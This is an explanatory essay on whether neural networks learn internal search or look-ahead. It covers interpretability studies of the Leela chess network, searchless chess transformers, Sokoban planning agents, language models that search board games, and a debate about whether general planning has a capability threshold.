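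They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. In layer 10, patching the arrival square of the third half-move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the arrival square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

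Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carried information from the third half-move's square back to the first's. Removing that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict the third half-move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random parameters. A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the patching results are better evidence that Leela's choice depends on the future move.

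This evidence comes from puzzles that the team chose as likely to require look-ahead. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The team also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so the experiments did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

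### Look-ahead or familiar patterns

One critic argued that the network could have learned patterns that span several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice might include the fact that a rook can reach h4, so patching h4 would disrupt the pattern. Unlike a search algorithm, such a pattern would be useless in positions that don't resemble the ones in training.

The critic tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move, and the network chose that move in slightly more than half of them. It did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, although a player who calculates usually finds longer ones harder. Its estimated chance of winning averaged around 40 per cent in the mates it solved and 30 per cent in those it missed, whereas a player who had seen a forced mate would have been almost certain of winning.

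Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela, so many of its correct first moves were partly luck. He agreed that look-ahead might contribute only a small part of its strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic's results are therefore good evidence against deliberate calculation in those problems, but they don't explain the patching effects in puzzles that Leela could handle.

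In a forum post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguished look-ahead from search. A network might look ahead without searching if it examined only one promising line and fell back on a safe move when that line turned out badly. Jenner suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but thought it unlikely to contain a retargetable search.

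The critic suggested testing this by retraining the network on helpmates, puzzles in which both players cooperate to get one of them checkmated. A general look-ahead mechanism should transfer to the new goal, but many patterns for beating an unwilling opponent would not. Jenner expected the network to learn helpmates faster than an untrained one, but mainly by reusing patterns, so even a clear gain would be hard to interpret.

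### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network. In most kinds of puzzle, the square of the fifth half-move affected the network's choice of first move. A probe for the seventh half-move had low accuracy, though better than on a random network, so Cruz places the limit of Leela's look-ahead near the seventh half-move.

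The effect depended strongly on how the moves were related. The fifth half-move mattered a lot when the opponent had recaptured on the squares where the player's first two moves landed, but barely mattered when it captured the piece the opponent had just moved. A chess program's tree search applies the same procedure to both cases. However, some attention heads responded to the same pattern of squares whether it began at the first half-move or the third, so the network seems to reuse part of its machinery at different depths.

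Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the information about a later move in one line often made Leela favour the other line. This is evidence that Leela compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz still could not determine whether Leela was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network and identified the 100 internal features that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared roughly 13 features, or about 7 per cent of their combined size. The network therefore processes its candidate moves in parallel and mostly separately. Part of this separation comes from the output layer's design, which scores each move from the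 activations of the squares where the move starts and ends. Separate processing is compatible with search, but a network that scored each move independently by rules of thumb could show it too.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela's chess network sometimes finds a forced checkmate but doesn't play it, unlike a conventional chess program, which plays the checkmate it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading out the network's preferred move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

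On these puzzles too, the network showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, though somewhat more weakly. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers were biased towards safe play, so they edited the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. It then solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the edit raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network also failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

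Lin and colleagues give an example of the same weakness. White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and ranks a pawn capture higher. When they remove a white pawn that plays no part in the checkmate, the probability rises to 91.7 per cent.

So look-ahead is only one influence on Leela's choice. Comparing the network's own estimates of the result after each move would often have corrected the mistake. In 97 per cent of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it played. But the network would have had to run again on each resulting position to make this comparison, which a single pass doesn't allow. When the researchers ran the engine's training search on the same puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move.

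Training can recover some of this lost accuracy. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, let a Leela network play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77 to 81 per cent. The correct move had been its second choice in 71 per cent of the puzzles it originally failed, and after training it still failed every puzzle in which it had given that move a probability below about 5 per cent. The training promoted moves that already had some probability, so the increase is weaker evidence of deeper look-ahead than it might seem.

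A second network, trained only on puzzles, improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points of playing strength. A player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score only about 18 per cent against them. Most studies of Leela's look-ahead use puzzles, so they measure only part of what makes it good at chess.

### Strong chess without a tree search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to replace search in chess. They used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave them 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move in the current position, and the program picks the best.

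The program compares about 30 candidates per move, although the paper describes this as playing without explicit search. By Vendrov's count, that comparison makes it slightly search-like. It doesn't build a tree of later positions, and the table shows how much such a tree adds for other networks. Policy players choose the move with the highest probability, and value players choose the move that leads to the best-rated position.

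| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

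The tree searches ran 400 simulations per move. With tree search, Leela is 440 points above the better of its two versions without a tree, which gives it an expected score of about 93 per cent against that version. DeepMind's network is 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. The puzzle column understates this gap because the network solves over 95 per cent of the puzzles. The comparison between families is rough because the networks were trained differently, and Leela and AlphaZero could also use the earlier moves of the game.

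On the chess site Lichess, DeepMind's network was rated 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling such networks grandmasters, partly because none of them has a rating from slow games. Slow games would be a harder test because a person can use the extra time to examine more lines, while the network does the same calculation for each position however much time it has.

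Adding layers gives a network more serial steps. Ruoss and colleagues tried this with smaller networks that all had the same number of parameters. The 8-layer network solved 79.5 per cent of puzzles, the 16-layer network 81.3 per cent, and the 32-layer network 79.5 per cent. As in the star-graph experiments, extra layers made more look-ahead possible but did not ensure that training would produce it.

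The network also has trouble finishing games from winning positions. When it can force a win in several ways, the moves often get nearly the same top score. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but started a line that needed five. On the next turn, it might switch to another line, because it has no record of its earlier plan. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that lets Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five look certain to win.

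It also can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition, because its input doesn't include earlier positions. The robot's state had the same kind of gap when it left out the parcel. More look-ahead wouldn't fix this unless the input also changed.

### Sokoban agents that use extra time

Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is closer to Vendrov's exception, because a program can generate new levels at random. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained agents to play it using only rewards, without giving them a search program or a model of the game. Their network is recurrent, so it carries its activations from one step to the next and can process them further. The agent solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move.

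Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave studied a network of this type, with only 1.29 million parameters, in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). The agent often walked back and forth at the start of a level, even though every step carried a small penalty. It did this less when it was given extra computing steps first, so it had apparently been using some of those moves to gain computing time. The benefit of extra steps appeared early in training and later faded on the easier levels.

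Extra computation could help without any planning, for example by giving the network a more accurate picture of the level. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues looked for the plans directly. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these readings form a map of the intended route.

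The map changed as the network computed. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets, and the network replaced parts that didn't work. The researchers could make the agent follow a different route by editing the activations to represent it. The plans emerged in training at around the same time as the ability to benefit from extra steps. This is stronger evidence of search than the Leela studies provide, because it connects a visible plan, its revision and the use of extra time.

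*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) traces part of the mechanism. Certain activations represent a move in a particular direction from a particular square, and others extend the route from there. An activation's strength works like an evaluation, so stronger branches survive and weaker ones disappear. The network represents a separate route for each box instead of treating the whole level as one state. This saves computation, but the routes can interfere with each other, much as the robot could lock doors on its way out that it needed on the way back.

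The boxes and targets can start in different positions, so the agent's goal varies in the same limited way as the destination of A*. These studies did not test whether it could leave a box in a corner or solve a level without entering certain squares. Their results fit Vendrov's prediction about irregular domains but don't isolate the cause, because the Sokoban network also differs from Leela's in being recurrent and storing much less knowledge. The maze network discussed earlier also learned on varied layouts, but the experiments on it tested where it went, not whether it compared routes.

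### Language models that search board games

A language model can search in two ways without fitting the whole search into one forward pass. Schultz and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They first trained a model to track the board, choose legal moves and estimate who would win, because ordinary language models had trouble even with noughts and crosses.

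In external search, a conventional program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and uses the model to propose moves, work out the resulting positions and evaluate them. Because the model replaces the game engine, a mistake about the rules would carry into every later position in that branch. In internal search, the model writes out a tree of possible moves with its estimates as a chain of thought, then gives its choice.

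Both methods made the model substantially stronger than choosing a move directly, and with search its chess reached grandmaster level. In external search, a program keeps an exact record of every branch. In internal search, the model has to reproduce that record in text and could lose branches, but it doesn't need an outside program to manage the search. Both methods still need a good evaluation of positions. Stockfish supplied it in the chess-puzzle experiment with an outside evaluator, whereas here the model has to evaluate positions itself.

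### The systems compared

In the table, "not tested" means not tested in the studies described here. The Elo figures come from the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, and the look-ahead results for Leela come from a related version of its network.

| System | Goals | Evaluation | Look-ahead | Domain | Can use extra time | Level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela's network alone | Winning; others not tested | Learned; can override a correct line | About seven half-moves, weak at the end | Chess; others not tested | No | 2292 Elo |
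| Leela with tree search | Winning; others not tested | Learned, averaged over many positions | Grows with the search | Chess; others not tested | Yes | 2858 Elo |
| DeepMind's chess network | Winning; others not tested | Learned from Stockfish; poor at ranking sure wins | One half-move by comparing moves; internal look-ahead not tested | Chess; others not tested | No | 2299 Elo |
| Sokoban agents | Any layout of boxes and targets; others not tested | Learned; stronger routes replace weaker ones | Improves with extra steps | Sokoban; others not tested | Yes | More levels solved with extra steps |
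| Language model with external search | Winning; others not tested | Learned | Grows with the search | Several board games; unfamiliar games not tested | Yes | Grandmaster level in chess |
| Language model with internal search | Winning; others not tested | Learned and written out | As far as the written tree | Several board games; unfamiliar games not tested | Yes, by writing more | Stronger than without search |

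## Whether falling just short makes a large difference

Leela's network and the Sokoban agents lack several properties of general-purpose search but are still very good at their own games. People disagree about how much ability a language model would lose without those properties. Readers of *Searching for Search* raised the question in 2022, and a longer debate in 2023 was about whether general planning has a threshold.

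### The exchange of 2022

In the comments under *Searching for Search*, one reader argued that anyone who could recognise general-purpose search in code would know enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind. This reader would therefore be very impressed if someone found such a search in a language model. Another reader expected language models to contain many small, specialised searches, and saw no reason why progress had to involve a change in kind.

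A third reader, who also took a gradual view, thought general-purpose search might require too many resources to use in most situations. This reader added that a language model could do something just short of it and still function about the same.

The reader who had started the discussion was sceptical and asked for an example. The reader guessed that the gradualist meant something like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, getting further training on chess, forming an abstract model of the game and searching it for good moves with some simple heuristics. The reader agreed that such a model would function about the same, but doubted that it was "just short" of general-purpose search, because it has some of the properties but the missing ones "seem pretty darn important".

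The two were probably making different comparisons. The gradualist's claim reads most naturally as a comparison with a model that has the full search. The sceptic asked for something that would bring no clear increase in capabilities, which compares it with a model that has no search. A GPT-3 that has learned to search in chess fits the sceptic's request, because it is about as good as plain GPT-3 at everything except chess. The gradualist hadn't proposed this example, so it doesn't refute their claim.

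The gradualist replied that nobody knows what general-purpose search would look like inside a language model, and that a model might do something equivalent without people recognising it as search. A large collection of heuristics might also get a model quite far, though the gradualist was least sure of this, because more varied training data pushes a model from memorising towards generalising. The gradualist thought more powerful models would probably lie on a spectrum, using search for more things as their heuristics fitted new tasks less well, and might eventually use it for everything. The gradualist didn't know where the cutoff was, or whether there was one.

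### Restoring the missing properties of the chess search

Neither reader described a system that lacks only one property, but we can derive such systems from the chess example. Suppose the fine-tuned GPT-3 looks four half-moves ahead, aims only to checkmate its opponent, and scores positions by a few rules of thumb about winning. It then lacks a choice of goals, scoring that fits the goal, enough depth, and other domains. Suppose also that it always has enough computing time, so that we can set efficiency aside.

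If the chess program gains only the ability to accept new goals, it can solve a selfmate in two moves, a puzzle in which White forces Black to give checkmate. The puzzle ends within four half-moves, so the program can search to the end and needs only to test whether the goal is met. It still can't play a full game well if it is barred from moving its queen, because the scores it uses to judge positions rely on queen attacks.

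A chess program that gains only more depth can find a mate in six, which takes eleven half-moves. If it gains only the ability to learn new domains, it can play a version of chess in which pawns also move backwards, though it will undervalue the pawns. It still can't play draughts, which has no checkmate and so requires a new goal as well. Gaining only the ability to build a new score doesn't help it with any new task while checkmate is its only goal, although it might improve its ordinary play.

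| Task | What the search has to gain |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary game at its present strength | Nothing |
| Mate in six | Depth |
| Selfmate in two | Goals |
| Chess with pawns that can also move backwards | Domains |
| Selfmate in six | Goals and depth |
| A game won without moving the queen | Goals and scoring |
| The parcel errand through twelve doors | Goals, domains, and either scoring or depth |
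| A week of errands around a full calendar | All four |

Scoring and depth can make up for each other in the parcel errand, so the robot needs only one of them. A robot that looks four doors ahead reaches N32 if it scores rooms by their distance from the parcel, and a robot that looks twelve doors ahead reaches it without a score.

Each property opens more tasks when the search already has the other three:

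| Property | Tasks it opens alone | Tasks it opens when the other three are present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | 1 | 5 |
| Scoring | 0 | 2 |
| Depth | 1 | 3 |
| Domains | 1 | 3 |

The numbers depend on the choice of tasks, but the pattern should appear wherever many tasks need several properties together. On this list, the sceptic is right about the chess search, which can do one of the eight tasks. A search that lacks only one property can do three to six, depending on which property is missing.

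How often each task comes up also matters. With equal weights, a search that lacks only new goals has a breadth score B of 3/8, or 0.375. If ordinary chess gets 90 per cent of the weight and the other seven tasks share the rest equally, the same search scores about 0.93. A user who mostly plays ordinary chess would hardly notice the missing property, and the gradualist would be right about that user.

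### A threshold like Turing-completeness

Ruthenis's claim that a system either has or lacks general intelligence, in his sense of an algorithm that can plan with any world model the system builds, rests on four premises in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*:

1. Some capabilities are all-or-nothing.
2. General planning is one of them.
3. Systems without it can only recombine methods they already have.
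4. The most valuable tasks need it.

His main example for the first premise is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A device that checks whether the brackets in a formula match, with ten internal states and no other memory, can keep track of at most nine open brackets, so it fails on a formula with ten open at once. Adding states raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A device with a counter that can grow without limit can check any formula.

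Ruthenis also cites probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty lead to a single set of rules. He therefore thinks the structure of the world may allow only one way to implement certain capabilities.

One commenter could see a sharp line only when considering an ideal computer with infinite memory. Every physical machine has a finite number of states, so strictly speaking it resembles the limited bracket checker. To this commenter, general ability seemed to vary widely among actual minds, partly because of differences in resources.

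Ruthenis sees memory limits as a difference of quantity, and notes that people can extend their memory with pen and paper. The bracket checkers partly support his view. One more bit of memory doubles the number of brackets a counter can track, while a device with a separate rule for each number has to double its rules to do the same. But if both have a fixed budget, the counter is just more efficient, which is a matter of degree.

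The commenter cfoster0 accepted that there is a threshold but thought it was very low. Even extremely simple systems, such as computers with a single instruction, can be Turing-complete. Computers passed this threshold decades ago, and most of the improvement since then has come from more memory and better programs. cfoster0 suggested that the neural networks of 1995 may already have passed the equivalent threshold for cognition.

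Ruthenis replied that if such simple systems could use a general problem-solving algorithm efficiently, people would have discovered it by hand and would now use it for everything from calculators to image recognition. In his view, the algorithm becomes useful only in a system that already has a complicated world model and many heuristics. cfoster0 answered that general algorithms can be simple and already known, but inefficient.

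Universal search fits cfoster0's description because it is about as general as a procedure can be but too slow to be useful. A system can therefore have an all-or-nothing property without being capable, so Ruthenis needs a threshold that combines generality with efficiency. Turing-completeness is a poor model for that threshold because it sets no limit on how long a computation can take.

### Crossing a threshold gradually

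Another commenter agreed that universality is binary but expected the qualities behind it, such as how complex and general a system's heuristics are, to improve fairly continuously. A system would become universal when these qualities passed some threshold, without a sudden jump in what it could do. The commenter thought the language models of 2023 might already have passed that threshold.

Someone else proposed a geometric series as a better picture than a simple yes or no. One way to read it is that each new idea leads on average to r further ideas. Starting from one idea, the total after n rounds is

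1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

With unlimited rounds and r below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r), which is 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. At r = 1 it grows for ever. With a limited number of rounds, the change is less abrupt:

| Further ideas per idea (r) | Total after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
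| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million |

A system just below the threshold is almost indistinguishable from one just above it after ten rounds, but the gap is enormous after a thousand. In this model, a small shortfall therefore matters mainly on long tasks where nobody else contributes ideas. However, the model assumes that r stays constant, and a field may run out of easy ideas long before the thousandth round.

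Ruthenis's own explanation of the jump is similar. He says that below the threshold a system needs outside signals, such as the results of experiments, to adapt its heuristics to a new field. Above it, the system can form a concept, use that concept to form another, and continue by itself.

The commenter who expected continuous trends accepted that this would create a new feedback loop, but said that others already exist, such as AI helping researchers build better AI. The commenter wasn't sure why the new loop would be much more powerful. Ruthenis answered that existing data may be enough to determine many discoveries that nobody has made, and that a system could find these by thinking, which is faster than running experiments. He cited programs that solve protein folding more efficiently than the best methods people had worked out by hand.

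That example supports the claim about data more than the claim about a threshold, because the protein programs are narrow systems by his own standard and still found the better method.

### What people owe to culture

Ruthenis's evidence that general planning exists comes from people. If nobody had it, he would expect animals to have a wider variety of mental abilities, including some that people couldn't understand. Octopuses, for example, might regularly do things that benefited them for reasons no human could work out. Instead, people seem able to model the thinking of any animal.

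cfoster0 attributes these abilities to language and culture. In cfoster0's view, the world was once as incomprehensible to people as to other species, and people came to understand it only as they accumulated observations, tools and concepts.

cfoster0 considered three places where a threshold might lie. In the architecture of minds, there is a sharp line between systems with and without a usable memory, but many animals crossed it long ago. General algorithms exist too, and nothing suggests that humans have a special one. The large difference is in the content that minds have accumulated, and content grows continuously. Another commenter made a similar case using two books by Joseph Henrich, *The Secret of Our Success* and *The WEIRDest People in the World*. On this account, early language allowed slightly more abstract thought than other apes had, and later inventions such as writing extended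 it further.

Culture can replace much of a search. On the parcel errand, knowing two good stopping points removes nearly all of the search. If an earlier generation discovered those points and passed them on, its successors can look like far better planners without searching any better.

Ruthenis maintained that culture requires general planning. An animal has to try a new fruit to learn whether it is good, whereas a person who hears the rules of a game can work out a strategy before playing. cfoster0 objected that this comparison is unfair to animals because an animal without language couldn't be told the rules, even if it had the universal planning algorithm.

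A third participant asked why, if culture were enough, so few species had developed a culture as sophisticated as early humans had. Some initial mental ability may have been needed to start the process. Someone else suggested that hands were the reason, because they let humans get more use than other animals from tools and the knowledge of how to use them.

The evidence fits both accounts, since humans differ from other animals in language, culture, hands and brains all at once. This weakens one argument for a threshold in AI, because the large gap between people and apes need not come from a small difference in how individuals plan. cfoster0 and Ruthenis ended their discussion without agreeing, and both thought settling the matter would take empirical work.

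### A large stock of known methods

Ruthenis accepts that a language model can handle almost any prompt by combining ready-made methods. A thousand methods in chains of five give 10¹⁵ combinations. He also concedes that learning a hundred board games may let a model play the next one, and that with enough variety, such learning could in principle lead to general intelligence. But he expects this route to require an impractical amount of resources.

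This makes the third premise a claim about how many tasks a limited number of types can cover. If they cover nearly all tasks, a system that can handle those types loses little by lacking general planning. Ruthenis acknowledges that nobody knows how many types there are, or in which directions a trained model generalises easily.

He suggested a test that would be harder to pass by recombination. The experimenter picks an obscure branch of mathematics and trains a model only on what people knew up to a certain date. The model then has to work through the later discoveries, with guidance at each step. Each step is small, but together they cover too much to manage in one step, so the model has to keep using concepts it has only just formed.

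Another commenter predicted that good tests would show modest ability of this kind in the language models of 2023 and steady improvement after that. Ruthenis saw a less than 2 per cent chance that GPT-4 already had a weak form of general intelligence. He was about 70 per cent confident that the training methods of the time, or obvious changes to them, couldn't produce it.

The fourth premise is that nothing short of general planning can do the most valuable work. Ruthenis gives the example of inventing a new field of mathematics, which requires understanding and using objects that follow unfamiliar rules. He calls this ability general intelligence, and thinks a system without it isn't much use for research.

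cfoster0 pointed out that people had once expected logic, strategy games, language and art to require some core of general ability, and that engineers had then managed each of them separately. Programs that prove theorems or satisfy long lists of constraints are also useful without being general. Even if inventing a field requires general planning, much valuable work within existing fields may not, so this premise is weaker than the other three.

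### A mechanism that arrives before its effects

Ruthenis adds that a system may need time to make full use of its general intelligence. At first, the mechanism could get little computing power, be overridden by older heuristics, or be used only rarely, and the system might be unskilled at directing it. He compares this with early humans, who had brains of modern size but lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before building civilisations.

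A similar delay occurs in grokking, where a network gradually builds the machinery for a task during training, then suddenly becomes much better at it. Ruthenis regards the arrival of general intelligence as the most extreme possible case. He doubts that the delay would be long, because developers might give the new mechanism far more computing power than it needs.

The caveat makes his theory more plausible and harder to test. Steady progress is no longer evidence against a threshold, because a weak general system would behave much like an advanced system without general intelligence. Ruthenis accepts that observers couldn't easily tell the two apart by their behavior and would need to examine their internals. He complains that the opposing view is also hard to test, because someone who expects larger language models to become general can always ask for another tenfold increase in size.

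### Ruthenis's view in 2025

Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* in March 2025. He expected continued progress from language models but thought no known way of improving them would be enough for AGI.

That September, he commented on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that, after using OpenAI's o3 for mathematics and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 for programming, he was more certain that language models would not become AGI. He saw no reason to think they were on a "sliding scale" towards it.

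He compared them with a gigantic lookup table that imitates a general intelligence. With unlimited size, the table would imitate it perfectly, despite having a completely different internal structure. With less computing power, the imitation would quickly get worse. On the parcel errand, a sixth parcel would increase such a table from 279 billion entries to about 22.6 trillion.

His other comparison was with Cyc, a project that tried to build a general reasoner by entering facts and rules of thumb by hand. It reached 30 million entries and took about 200 million dollars and 2,000 years of human work. Ruthenis thinks deep learning is the same bet on accumulated expertise, although training is a far more efficient way to add it.

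In the same comment, he gave language models a chance of about 20 per cent of becoming a transformative technology, possibly one capable of wiping out humanity, without ever being general inside. He agreed that policy should be largely the same either way, and so conceded much of the fourth premise. His remaining claim is mainly about structure and the computing power required. He thought a large enough stock of methods could do the work, but expected developers to run out of computing power first.

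Vladimir Nesov answered that a language model's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad made it much harder to rule out AGI at the current scale. He thought the clearest gap was continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, and that closing it might not require larger models. GPT-6 Astra's results a year later in the games without instructions are evidence against a very low ceiling, although Ruthenis's objection to newly invented games applies to them.

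### When a missing property costs little and when it costs much

Noughts and crosses is the easiest case. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, so training need not produce a search. Only 5,478 positions can occur, and a player who has the right answer for each can play perfectly without looking ahead.

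Varied tasks are different. Hubinger and colleagues describe a simple model in which training has a fixed amount of optimization, P, to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend part of it, f(x), on a search that contributes x to every task, and divides the rest among the tasks. The total for each kind of task is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 units, and building a search that contributes 20 units to every kind of task uses 6,000 of them. With ten kinds of task, stored methods alone give 1,000 units per kind, compared with 420 if training also builds the search. At 300 kinds, the two designs are equal. At 10,000 kinds, stored methods alone give 1 unit per kind, and the design with search gives 20.4.

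In the model, N counts kinds of task, not individual tasks. If 10,000 tasks fall into 100 groups, each with its own shared method, N is 100 and stored methods win by 100 to 60. Ruthenis and his critics disagree about something close to this: he thinks new kinds of problem keep arising, while they think most problems resemble earlier ones.

Task length also matters. Suppose a system's known methods cover 99 per cent of the steps it meets, and it fails whenever it meets one they don't. If the gaps occur at random, it completes 90 per cent of ten-step tasks, 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks and less than 1 per cent of 500-step tasks. If the uncovered steps all occur in a few unusual tasks, it does much better on the rest, however long they are. A person who can supply the missing steps would have to help only about once in a hundred steps, so the same gap may be only a minor nuisance under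 supervision.

A missing property can go unnoticed for a long time when the problems are familiar. Willison (2023) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who said that language models failed badly at simple stacking and graph-colouring problems unless their training data included something similar. These problems require a solver to try something and go back if it doesn't work. By 2026 the best language model solved most of the block-stacking tasks in a planning test, but a simple strategy works for those tasks. The result therefore doesn't show how much worse the model would do on a stacking problem without such a shortcut.

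Outside tools can also supply what a system lacks. Hubinger and colleagues note that a built-in tree search reduces the benefit of learning one, and the Leela engine's network plays far better with tree search than alone. Better context management raised Astra's scores in the games without instructions. One of Ruthenis's commenters expected language models with tools and a lasting memory to become general gradually, by looking up unfamiliar subjects, experimenting and storing the results.

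A tool helps only if the system can give it the right problem, though, and a planner can't make up for an incomplete description. Search depth, exact records and checks of finished plans are relatively easy to supply from outside, but the choice of what to represent is harder to supply, and people had to make it for GPS.
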